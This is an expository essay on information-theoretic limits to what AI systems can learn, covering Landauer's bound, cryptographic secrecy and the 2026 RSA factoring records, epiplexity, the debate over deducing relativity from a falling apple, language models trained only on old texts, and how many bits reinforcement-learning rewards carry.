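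Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, compare the energy use of language models with Landauer's limit. They estimate that a model uses 1.8 joules to produce one token. Counting a token as 12 bits, they put the minimum at 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, which is 5 × 10¹⁹ times lower.

That ratio is a poor guide to how much energy engineers could save. The minimum covers only erasing the 12 bits of the finished token, but producing the token takes around 10¹² arithmetic operations, and ordinary circuits erase many bits in each. Litowitz and colleagues also estimate that a single logic gate uses 1,000 to a million times Landauer's minimum, which is a better guide to how far conventional gates could improve. Larger savings would require fewer operations, reversible circuits, or less energy used for moving data and cooling.

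Takahashi and Hayashi propose rating AI systems by how much they learn per joule, and show that such a rating can easily mislead. A machine that starts with a blank memory can in principle copy any amount of data into it while releasing almost no heat. Its score would have no upper limit, but only because the rating leaves out the energy used beforehand to blank the memory. They therefore want anyone who reports a rating to state which energy uses it includes.

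Their worked example compares two versions of Pythia, a family of public language models. The larger version uses 2.98 bits to encode each token of a test text, and the smaller uses 3.44. Over a billion tokens, the difference is 4.5 × 10⁸ bits. Training the larger version took about 4.4 × 10⁹ joules more, so it saved about 0.1 bits per extra joule. This figure depends on the length of text chosen, and ten billion tokens would have given one bit per joule. It can be used to rank models tested in the same way, but it isn't comparable to Landauer's 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, because it counts bits saved on a test and Landauer's figure counts bits stored in a memory.

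### Energy from information and energy found with it

An agent that draws energy directly from information can get at most kT ln 2 per bit. Enough perfect readings of gas molecules to fill a billion one-terabyte drives would yield about 23 joules, which could lift a kilogram a little over two metres.

Information can also help an agent find energy that already exists. Suppose one of a million plots of land has a million barrels of oil beneath it. Identifying the plot takes 20 bits. In a Szilard engine, 20 bits of information about molecules would yield at most 6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, while burning the oil releases about 6 × 10¹⁵ joules. In Sagawa and Ueda's inequality, the oil's energy is part of the free-energy term, −ΔF, which does not depend on how many bits it took to find the oil.

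A power station shows how little the information term matters at everyday scales. For an engine that takes heat Q from a source at temperature T_H and discards some of it at a lower temperature T_L, Sagawa and Ueda's limit becomes

W ≤ (1 − T_L/T_H) Q + kT_L I

With steam at 600 kelvin and cooling water at 300 kelvin, the first term allows half a joule of work from every joule of heat, without any information about individual molecules. Each bit of information about the molecules could add 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules through the second term. A ceiling on an agent's resources that counted only the second term would omit nearly all the energy that people and machines use. How much energy someone who finds oil can use from it depends on the drill, the engine and who owns the land.

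## What changes when computing power is limited

The theorems of information theory assume an agent that draws every conclusion its data support, which would take unlimited computing power. Real agents have limited hardware and time, so they may fail to learn something that their data fully determine, and fall far short of a theoretical limit. They can also improve greatly without new observations, by working out more of what their data already imply. Secret codes illustrate both effects. Some withhold the information needed to recover a message, but others protect it only by making the necessary computation too long.

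### A message that no computer can read

Suppose the owner of the five-switch lock wants to send its setting, 10110, to a friend over a line that anyone can tap. They have already agreed on a random five-digit key, 01101. The owner flips the setting's digits wherever the key has a 1 and sends the result, 11011. The friend flips the same digits back. Cryptographers call this a one-time pad.

An eavesdropper who sees 11011 learns nothing about the setting. For each of the 32 settings, exactly one key would have produced 11011, and all 32 keys were equally likely. The mutual information between the setting and the coded message is therefore zero, which Shannon called perfect secrecy. By the data processing inequality, no computation can raise it, so an eavesdropper, however intelligent, will guess the setting correctly one time in 32.

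Perfect secrecy requires a long key. Let M be the message, C the coded message and K the key. Anyone who has C and K can work out M, so someone with C alone can be no more uncertain about M than about K:

H(M|C) ≤ H(K)

Under perfect secrecy, seeing the ciphertext C leaves the uncertainty about the message M unchanged, so H(M|C) equals H(M). The key must therefore contain at least as many bits as the message. Each message also needs a new key, because an eavesdropper who sees two messages encrypted with the same key can compare them to find every position where the originals differ.

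Long keys are inconvenient, so most encryption uses short ones. A program called a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed, of perhaps 256 bits, into a long string that looks random, which the sender can use as the pad. By the inequality above, an eavesdropper then has at most 256 bits of uncertainty about the message, even if the message is a billion bits long. But finding the seed by trial and error could take 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, running at the physical limit of speed and testing one seed per operation, would need about 7 × 10¹⁸ years to make that many. This kind of protection is called computational secrecy, because the eavesdropper has nearly all the information but lacks the computing power to use it.

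### A private key in public view

The public key in RSA, an encryption system from 1977, contains all the information needed to find the private key. A user publishes the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone can encrypt a message with the product, but decrypting it requires the primes. Small primes would be insecure, since it takes only a moment to find that 3,233 is 53 × 61. A number has only one set of prime factors, so the product determines the primes. Two random 448-bit primes carry about 875 bits of information, and their 896-bit product contains all of it.

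Suppose the owner of the five-switch lock publishes the product of two primes and sets the switches to match five binary digits from the middle of the smaller one. By the classical measure, a visitor who has read the product has all five bits, but the visitor still has to guess the settings until someone factors the product.

Cryptographers rate such systems by the work needed to break them. *New RSA number factored* (2026) gives an 862-bit RSA key a security level of 74 bits, meaning that breaking it takes about 2⁷⁴ steps. These bits measure work, not information in Shannon's sense. A better algorithm can reduce the number of steps needed to factor a number, but it can't supply 74 bits of information that an attacker lacks about a password.

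### The factoring records of 2026

A company founded by RSA's inventors published a list of such products in 1991 and offered prizes for factoring them. The record reached 829 bits in 2020, after months on thousands of computers. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number from the list. Hall (2026), in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, cites an estimate by Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the 2020 team, that factoring this number should take about three times as much computation as the 829-bit one. An early report expressed doubt that AI had played any part, but later accounts credited AI agents and graphics processors (GPUs).

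Sixteen days after Lu's result, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the company's model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists both primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

Neither record required a new observation. The 862-bit number had been public since 1991, and it contained as much information about its factors then as it did in 2026.

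Most RSA keys in use have 2,048 bits. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that factoring one with the best published method would be about 35 billion times harder than factoring the 896-bit number. At the same efficiency, it would take about a trillion GPU-years. The estimate assumes that no one finds a better method, and nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that DeepMind's agents worked with cryptographers in November to find two cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit keys.

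On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the affected cryptographic systems. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they existed before anyone noticed them.

A mathematical advance may still be useless in practice. Anthropic found a new quantum attack on some of the codes meant to replace RSA. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers concluded that against current standards the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are already far from feasible.

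### Three paradoxes

Finzi and colleagues describe three paradoxes in classical information theory, each a provable statement that seems to conflict with experience.

According to the first statement, a fixed procedure cannot add information to its input. Yet pseudorandom generators turn short seeds into strings that nobody can predict in practice, and models can improve when they train on data that other programs generated.

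The second statement is that the order in which an observer learns things makes no difference to the total information:

H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y)

Someone who learns two large primes can easily predict their product, but someone with limited computing power who learns the product first can't predict the primes. Language models also predict English text better from left to right than from right to left.

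The third is that a model trained to predict data can at best reproduce the process that generated them. Finzi and colleagues quote a counterexample from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the name that a detective reveals at the end of a murder mystery, a model has to solve the crime from the clues. The author may have picked the murderer first and then invented the clues, without having to solve the crime.

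All three statements are true for an observer with unlimited computing power. Finzi and colleagues therefore define information relative to an observer with limited computing power.

### Structure and apparent randomness

Their definition starts from the shortest way to describe a set of data in two parts. The first part is a program P that assigns a probability to every possible data set. The second is the code needed to specify the actual data, given those probabilities. Only programs that finish within a time limit T are allowed. Among these, let P* be the one that minimises

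length of P + average of log₂ [1/P(X)]

The length of P* in bits is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from them. The second term, calculated for P*, is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to that observer.

A million fair coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can assign every sequence the same probability. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very little of either. The two classical measures, entropy and the length of the shortest program that produces the data, don't match how random the data looks when a pseudorandom generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million digits. The output has an entropy of at most 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues proved that for an observer who cannot break the generator,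 the time-bounded entropy is nearly a million bits and the epiplexity is close to zero, so the computation has created apparent randomness but almost no structure. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

### Estimates from training curves

Nobody can search all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks instead. While a network trains, they record its loss, which is the number of bits needed to encode each new piece of data before the network learns from it. The loss falls as the network learns patterns. The area between the loss curve and its final level roughly estimates epiplexity, and the final loss multiplied by the size of the data set gives the time-bounded entropy.

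Suppose a network's loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens. The area between the loss curve and its final level is one million bits, which is roughly how much structure the network has absorbed. Encoding another million tokens would take 3 million bits, and this is the part that still looks random. If the loss never falls, all the data look random. If it drops at once and then stays level, the pattern was simple. Finzi and colleagues vary the network's size and training length to find the shortest total description within a fixed computing budget.

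This method isn't rigorous, because the area may not equal the length of any program that runs in the time allowed. A slower method trains a second network, the student, on samples from the first, the teacher. The KL divergence between teacher and student, summed over every step, gives the approximate length of an explicit code for the student. The first method's figures are usually several times larger, but both methods tend to rank data sets in the same order.

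### Cellular automata, chaos and chess

The clearest experiments used cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are either on or off, and at each step a fixed rule updates every cell based on its own state and its two neighbours' states. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits specify one. Finzi and colleagues ran three of these rules for 48 steps from random rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The first row and the rule determine the last row, so the last row's classical entropy given both is zero.

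| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model quickly learned to predict the result | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | Highest possible | Almost none |
| 54 | The model kept improving slowly | Medium | High |

Rule 54 produces patterns that move along the row and collide, and a model can learn to recognise them. In a further test, one model predicted the last row directly while another worked through the rows in between. With little computing power, the step-by-step model did worse. Above a certain amount of computing power, it suddenly did better and the measured epiplexity dropped, probably because the model had learned to apply the rule itself repeatedly. A model with less computing power needed a longer list of patterns because it couldn't run this method, which is short to describe but slow to carry out.

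Another test hid some of the starting cells from the model. With rule 30 and four steps, the model could still learn to make the best possible predictions, but the computation needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as would be expected if the model was trying every way of filling them in. The program that generated the data never had to do this, so the model had learned a procedure that the program did not contain.

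Chaotic equations also produce a mixture of randomness and structure. Finzi and colleagues use the Lorenz equations, a simple model of air currents, as an example. An observer with limited computing power can't predict the system's exact state far ahead but can learn how often it visits each region of its possible states. An agent in a chaotic environment may therefore learn the odds of each outcome well, even when it can't predict which one will occur.

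To test the effect of order, researchers trained models on records of chess games. One version gave the moves and then the final position, which is easy to work out from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to infer how the players might have reached it. Both versions contain the same information, but the second was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training, the model trained on the second version judged which side was winning more accurately, though the two models did equally well at chess puzzles.

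Finzi and colleagues point out that high epiplexity does not guarantee success at any particular task, since a model may learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to the task. Among the natural data sets they compared, web text had the highest epiplexity, while more than 99% of the information in a large set of small images was random detail. The number of bits in an agent's observations is therefore a poor guide to how much the agent can learn from them.

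### Disagreements about the measure

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), an earlier proposal by Yilun Xu and colleagues, also makes information depend on the observer. It measures how much an observation improves the best prediction the observer can make using a fixed family of methods. An encrypted message may contain all the information about the original and still provide almost no usable information. Decrypting it makes the information usable, so processing can increase this measure.

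Finzi and colleagues object that this measure limits only the computation needed to use a prediction method, not the computation needed to find it. Suppose someone encrypts a thousand messages with one fixed key. The family of short, fast programs includes a decryption program that already contains the key, so the messages count as readable even if finding the key would take longer than the age of the universe. The formal definition of epiplexity has the same weakness, because it limits the best program's running time but not the time needed to find that program. Estimates from training curves avoid the problem by including training in the computing budget.

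Takahashi and Hayashi distinguish the program-length definition of epiplexity from a second meaning, the mutual information between an agent's memory and a chosen variable that describes its environment. The two measures can disagree. If the variable is the rules of chess, an agent that already knows the rules gains nothing on the second measure, however well it learns to play. Takahashi and Hayashi add that in complicated real settings there may be no single correct variable, so figures are comparable only between systems given the same test.

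The theory also does not fully explain the experimental results. Finzi and colleagues proved that the epiplexity of some data grows with the logarithm of the data's size, but they estimate far faster growth for natural data. Nobody can yet use epiplexity to calculate how much a given AI system could still learn from the data it has.

### Chess and mathematics without new observations

AlphaZero, the self-taught board-game program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows how much an agent can gain from computation alone. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning method each fit into a short program. In principle the rules determine the best move in every position, but there are far too many positions to check. After each round of games against itself, AlphaZero used the results to improve its judgement of positions and moves. After thousands of hours of processor time, its network held megabytes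 of chess knowledge.

AlphaZero could learn through self-play because the rules let it simulate every game exactly and see who won. An agent can't practise this way for a negotiation with a stranger unless it has an accurate model of the stranger, and it needs observations to build that model.

Mathematics resembles chess in this respect, since theorems follow from axioms and a computer can check a formal proof. Eisele notes that in November 2026 a research version of Claude proved that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different. The question of whether they differ is related to the P versus NP problem.

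Unlike AlphaZero, Claude had learned from a large amount of human writing, so its mathematical knowledge depended on earlier observations. But the proof came from reasoning about what mathematicians already knew, and no experiment or measurement would have supplied it.

### Deduction and ceiling arguments

An argument that observation puts a ceiling on what an agent can learn can be sound when it concerns contingent facts, meaning facts that could have been otherwise given everything the agent knows. For example, more computing power cannot reveal a lock combination that the owner chose by tossing coins, or the result of tomorrow's coin toss.

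The argument does not limit what an agent can work out from facts it already has. A flaw in a published program follows from the program's text, just as the factors of a number follow from the number. An agent that finds the flaw learns something useful without making a new observation. If the program runs a bank's computers, the agent may also gain control of money, although a random password it doesn't know could still stop it.

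Limited computing power can also keep an agent from learning as much as the theoretical limit allows. Finzi and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Ran Raz about a learner trying to find a hidden string of n binary digits. Each observation gives the learner a random set of positions and whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. For a string of 1,000 digits, slightly more than 1,000 observations are usually enough, but the standard method needs about a million bits of memory to store them. Raz proved that a learner whose memory grows more slowly than n² needs exponentially many observations.

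Unlike the limits on observation, the limits on computation can be loosened by better algorithms or more hardware. Any estimate of what an AI could deduce therefore depends on assumptions about future algorithms as well as on how much data the AI has. The best published method for factoring gives at least a rough estimate of the work required. But for most practical problems, such as designing a better battery from known physics and chemistry, nobody knows how much of the answer already follows from existing data or how much computation it would take to find.

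## Experiments on learning from little data

In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. This is the best-known claim about how much an intelligent agent could deduce from a few observations, and it started a long argument about what a picture contains. Researchers and hobbyists have since run small tests of related ideas, using unexplained computer files and language models trained only on old books.

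### A message in the stars

In the story, stars across the galaxy begin to brighten and dim, sending Earth one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each. The grid is one frame of a video from another universe, and a new frame arrives every ten years.

The people in the story have an average IQ of 140 and spend the decade between frames on analysis. Two theories of the first frame survive, one treating it as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space and the other as a cellular automaton. The second frame rules out the automaton. The third forces a major change to the equations of motion, and the fifth looks almost exactly as predicted. To guard against theories that merely fit the data, the scientists show bright students only the first 32 rows of a frame and check how well the students'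 models predict the other 224.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He accepts that there is a limit, since an extra bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit uncorrelated with some quantity provides no information about it. But he thinks this limit is far above what people, or the civilisation in his story, could reach.

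### Counting the bits in an apple video

The argument relies on Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express and gives shorter programs a higher starting probability. A theory that takes K bits to write down starts with a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, so K bits of evidence in its favour can make it a serious candidate. One LessWrong commenter guessed that general relativity would take less than a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. An uncompressed 640-by-480-pixel webcam frame, with 24 bits per pixel, holds 7.4 million bits, about 900 times as many.

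That comparison counts every bit in the frame, but only the bits that rival theories predict differently can help to choose between them. Suppose general relativity takes 1,000 more bits to write down than Newton's theory of gravity. It then starts out 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less probable, and the video must provide 1,000 bits of evidence in its favour before the two are equally probable. If both theories predict the same pixels, the video provides no evidence for one over the other.

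At the Earth's surface, the two theories differ by roughly one part in a billion. For an apple that falls one metre, they disagree about its position by about a nanometre. If d is the disagreement and σ is the camera's typical error, each frame favours the true theory by an average of

d² / (2σ² ln 2) bits

A camera that locates the apple to a tenth of a millimetre would supply about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ bits per frame. Collecting 1,000 bits would take 14 trillion frames, or about 15,000 years of video at 30 frames a second. Even this estimate assumes that the errors are independent and that no draught moves the apple by a nanometre.

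### Objections from a physicist

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, examined the claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Yudkowsky had said only that relativity would be under consideration, perhaps behind Newton's theory. titotal took him to mean that the AI would find it fairly likely, because a monkey at a typewriter could write down the equations without having learned anything.

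titotal agrees that the first few frames would be very informative. Two pictures of a slightly rotated apple could reveal that solid objects exist in three dimensions, and a third could reveal acceleration. Later frames mostly repeat what the earlier ones showed. A better camera doesn't necessarily help either, since a 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains almost nothing of use.

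The video also doesn't show the main fact about gravity, that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. If nothing else acted on them, each would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times harder. To measure this kind of attraction in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

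An AI watching two apples fall side by side sees them accelerate downwards but not towards each other. This could be because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, or because the ground pulls on everything equally. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture. The AI also couldn't find out that gravity weakens with the square of distance, because gravity's strength changes by only one part in three million over a one-metre fall.

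The early evidence for general relativity came from astronomy, not from watching apples fall. Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and astronomers needed telescopes and long records to measure the difference. Light passing close to the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree, and they needed photographs of an eclipse to measure that.

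titotal illustrated the post with a picture of an apple and one of grass, and revealed at the end that both were computer graphics. The software that made them used neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so an AI that deduced either theory from them would have been wrong about where they came from.

### Replies about simplicity, light and cameras

Several LessWrong readers defended parts of the claim. One questioned whether Newton's theory should start out favored over general relativity. If both theories fit the video, their ranking depends on which is simpler in its own terms. Einstein's central equation is very short once the mathematics of curved space is available, and a superintelligence would already have explored that mathematics. The reply was that relativity looks natural to someone who already knows how light and electromagnetism behave, as Einstein did, but an AI with three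 frames doesn't. A program that only needs to reproduce the fall can ignore both theories and use a constant downward acceleration.

Other readers argued that the picture contains much more than a fall. Shadows show where the light comes from, and water drops on the apple bend it. In principle, the colours of light from a hot object can lead to quantum theory, as they did for Max Planck in 1900. But a webcam reduces all the colours at each point to three numbers, too few to reconstruct the spectrum. An instrument that splits light into its colours would give the AI a much better chance of finding the theory.

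Some argued that the apple's existence is evidence about physics. Apples need chemistry, and whoever built the camera needed a universe that supports life, so the AI could discard any laws too simple to produce chemistry or life. This would favour richer theories if the AI could be sure it was not looking at a simulation or a cartoon.

The hardest problem may be describing everything between the laws of physics and the pixels. To explain a video with Newton's laws, an AI also has to describe a planet, an apple, a camera and how the camera turns light into numbers. These *bridge rules* can take far more bits than the laws. A reasoner that looks for the shortest total description may therefore choose stranger laws that need simpler bridge rules. One reader thought a megabyte of bridge rules and a gigabyte of video could be enough, but nobody has calculated either figure.

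No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction in full, because it would have to examine infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. A limited version would probably settle on fast approximations rather than quantum physics, which is very slow to simulate on an ordinary computer.

The apple claim is plausible if it means only that a superintelligence could include relativity in a long list of possible theories. It wouldn't need a webcam for that, since Bernhard Riemann worked out the necessary geometry decades before Einstein used it. Three ordinary frames are almost no evidence for the theory. Yudkowsky's broader point, that people extract much less from their data than they could, doesn't depend on the apple claim. titotal accepts that an AI could have found the laws of physics much faster than people did from the same experiments. An AI connected to the internet would also have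 the results of those experiments from the start.

### Decoding contests

In June 2022, a LessWrong member ran a contest to see whether people, rather than an ideal reasoner, could find the rule behind unexplained data. Readers received a file of 134,080 bits, presented as a message from aliens. They had two weeks to work out how it had been made, and they solved it in two days.

First they noticed that certain values recurred at every eighth byte. This suggested that the file was a list of 2,095 numbers in a format that most computers use for decimals. The list began 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65, 1.05. Readers then saw that some numbers were exactly half of an earlier one, and that many came in pairs such as −1.15 and 1.15. One reader worked out the whole rule. The program takes the next two unused numbers in the list, x and y, and adds three new ones to the end:

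xy + 1, x − y, y − x

If x or y is greater than 2 in size, it adds x/2 instead and uses up only x. A program based on this rule reproduced the file exactly.

Standard compression software had reduced the file only to 59% of its original size. The readers' program was about 300 characters long, or 2% of the original size, so nearly everything in the file was redundant.

The organiser later thought the contest had been too easy, because the file used a familiar human number format and recorded every step of the process. By contrast, a camera or telescope records only a small part of a much larger system, usually with noise. Some readers also pointed out that people can often decide between two interpretations by requesting particular data, but may never be able to if they can only receive what they are given.

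A harder file followed within weeks. According to *Challenge* (2022), the program that produced it was about as short as the first program and used only whole-number arithmetic, logic and lists, but took nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop. Its author doubted anyone would solve it. At that speed, someone guessing programs and running each to the end could test about 53,000 a year on one machine.

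### Language models that have read only old books

The same test is more realistic in physics, because historians know what evidence the discoverers had. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested training a language model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general test of whether an AI can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

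To get a model that has no knowledge of anything after 1911, researchers have to train a new one from scratch on old texts. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to forget everything after that year does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge affects the answer only indirectly.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built a language model called Machina Mirabilis. It has 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned, and its basic training used 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, one of Hla's own descriptions, further training rewarded the model for reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, including radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of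 metal.

*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a *Nature* article on these tests, reports that Hla gave the model evidence of this kind and a thought experiment about a lift that had helped Einstein towards general relativity. Asked about the photoelectric effect, the model once proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. It usually failed, producing sentences that sounded like old physics books but did not connect the observations.

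Even the good answer is hard to interpret, because the model's training texts may have described Planck's idea that hot objects emit energy in fixed amounts. Planck published the idea in 1900, and *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* lists physics texts from up to 1905 in the training of the model on which Hla based his reasoning experiments. A separate version, described in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, avoids this problem by using only texts from before 1900.

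The questions also contained a large hint. Physicists in 1900 knew thousands of facts, and part of Einstein's achievement was to see which few mattered. A model that is told about the photoelectric effect, and told that existing theory can't explain it, doesn't have to do that search.

### Talkie and the problem of leaks

The largest model of this kind in 2026 was Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes how it was built. Hassabis's test can't be used on Talkie, because physicists had already written at length about both relativity and quantum mechanics by 1930. Its developers instead tested it on Python, a programming language that didn't exist in 1930.

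Levine and colleagues showed a model some short Python functions and asked it to write others, with 100 chances at each. It solved a small share of the problems, and that share rose slowly with model size. All its correct answers were single lines or slight changes to the examples. For its best answer, the model saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the function that decodes it. The only change needed was from a plus sign to a minus sign. The researchers take this answer as a sign that the model understands inverse functions, but changing one character is weak evidence of that.

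They also trained a second model with the same design and the same amount of computation on modern web text. Talkie did worse than this model on standard tests, but removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the difference. Poor scans may explain some of the rest. With equal computation, models trained on raw machine transcriptions of old books reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same books, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

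Leaks are a problem here too. Talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War because some of its training texts had the wrong date or modern introductions. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leaks by measuring a model's surprisal, in bits per byte, on short descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, and then asking the model about those events. Surprisal should rise around the model's cutoff date, and a correct answer about a later event suggests a leak. A general check like this can still miss a single paragraph about Einstein, which would be enough to spoil a test on relativity.

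### What a small model's failure shows

If a model found relativity without leaks or hints, that would prove that the texts of 1911 contained enough information and that the model could use it. A failure would prove much less. Einstein succeeded with the evidence available at the time, so the failure of Machina Mirabilis must be due to the model or its training.

The strongest models of 2026 learned from far more text than survives from before 1911, so the same methods cannot produce an equally capable model that knows only the physics of that time. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as good as the original ChatGPT of 2022. An earlier cutoff would leave less text. Present training methods may therefore be unable to produce a model that passes the test, even if a model as capable as present ones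 could pass it.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, argues that the obstacle is more fundamental. He believes that language models can find patterns in many examples and deduce consequences from premises, but lack a mechanism for inventing new explanations. He argues that Einstein needed this third kind of reasoning, because he had too little data to succeed by finding patterns, and deduction cannot supply its own premises. Zahavy suggests that language models need realistic simulations of the physical world.

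One experiment supports a milder version of his view. Researchers at Harvard and MIT trained the same type of model as a language model to predict the orbits of planets. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* explains that they wanted to know whether the model had learned the principle behind the orbits or only how to continue them. When they examined the force law implied by its predictions, they found a different, incorrect law for each group of planets, as 张 reports.

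The apple video lacks the information needed to pick out Newton's law. The orbit data contain it, and Newton used such data, but the model could predict well without finding the law. It was trained to make accurate predictions, not to find a single short explanation that covers every case. This doesn't show that language models can never invent explanations. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers on the orbit experiment, called the result real conceptual progress. The disproof introduced some small new abstractions but also drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature.

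### How many bits a reward carries

The rewards Hla's model received for good answers gave it a little information about later physics. How much information rewards carry matters for AI more broadly, because developers now train models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and receives a score.

If the score is only pass or fail, an attempt supplies at most one bit on average. The model wrote the attempt itself, using what it already knew and some random numbers, so only the score is new information. A predictable score supplies less. If the model passes a task 1% of the time, each attempt supplies at most 0.08 bits on average, and if it never passes, the attempts supply none. A whole-number score from 0 to 10 could carry up to 3.5 bits. A model that runs programs or searches the web during an attempt also receives new observations, which can carry many more.

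Learning by imitation provides many more bits than learning from pass or fail results. A model trained to predict the next token of a text is given the correct token after each prediction. At three bits per token, a worked solution of 10,000 tokens contains 30,000 bits, while a pass or fail result for an attempt of the same length provides at most one bit.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated that moving from imitation to reinforcement learning reduces the information a model can learn from in an hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000. The factor grows with the length of the tasks, because a model that works for a million tokens before it gets a score receives only one bit of information for all that computation.

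John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab drew a more practical conclusion from the same fact in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). LoRA trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. In one experiment, a model attempted each of about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times, which gives at most one bit per attempt, or about 320,000 bits in total. The smallest standard add-on for that model has three million parameters, more than enough to store those bits. In their tests, training only this add-on from rewards worked as well as training every parameter in the model.

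### A 26-byte update

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), by John Morris and colleagues, went much further by training only 13 numbers. They started with a version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, that has about eight billion parameters. They fixed in advance a set of directions in which the model could change, then used reinforcement learning to set the 13 numbers, which control how far it moves in those directions. At 16 bits each, the numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. With this update, the model correctly answered 91% of the questions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

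On harder tests, including competition problems, training a thousandth as many parameters produced 90% of the usual improvement. This worked only with rewards, and models that learned by imitating worked solutions needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. A worked solution contains many details of wording and layout, which a model that imitates it has to learn along with the mathematics. A reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so nearly all its information is relevant.

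The sentence "Check each step carefully." is also 26 bytes long. It would help only a student who already knows arithmetic. The update probably works similarly, by bringing out abilities the model gained from training on trillions of tokens. The 208 bits specify only the change to the model, so reproducing the result also requires the other eight billion parameters.

For this reason, the number of bits in a model's rewards puts no useful limit on how much its performance can improve, though it does limit how many new, unrelated facts the model can learn from them. For example, a 208-bit update could store the settings of at most 41 five-switch locks set at random. Ord's factor is therefore a good guide to how slowly a model can learn such facts from rewards, but not to how quickly rewards can improve a skill it partly has. Some ceiling arguments apply the limit on learning facts to AI research,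 where much of the work may depend on improving existing skills.

### How much a parameter can hold

A model can also store only a limited amount of information. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), another group led by Morris measured this limit by training hundreds of models, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, on random strings. Random data contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As the amount of data grew, the number of bits stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. Doubling the number of binary digits used to store each parameter raised this figure only from 3.5 to 3.8. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier found a capacity of about two bits per parameter for facts about invented people.

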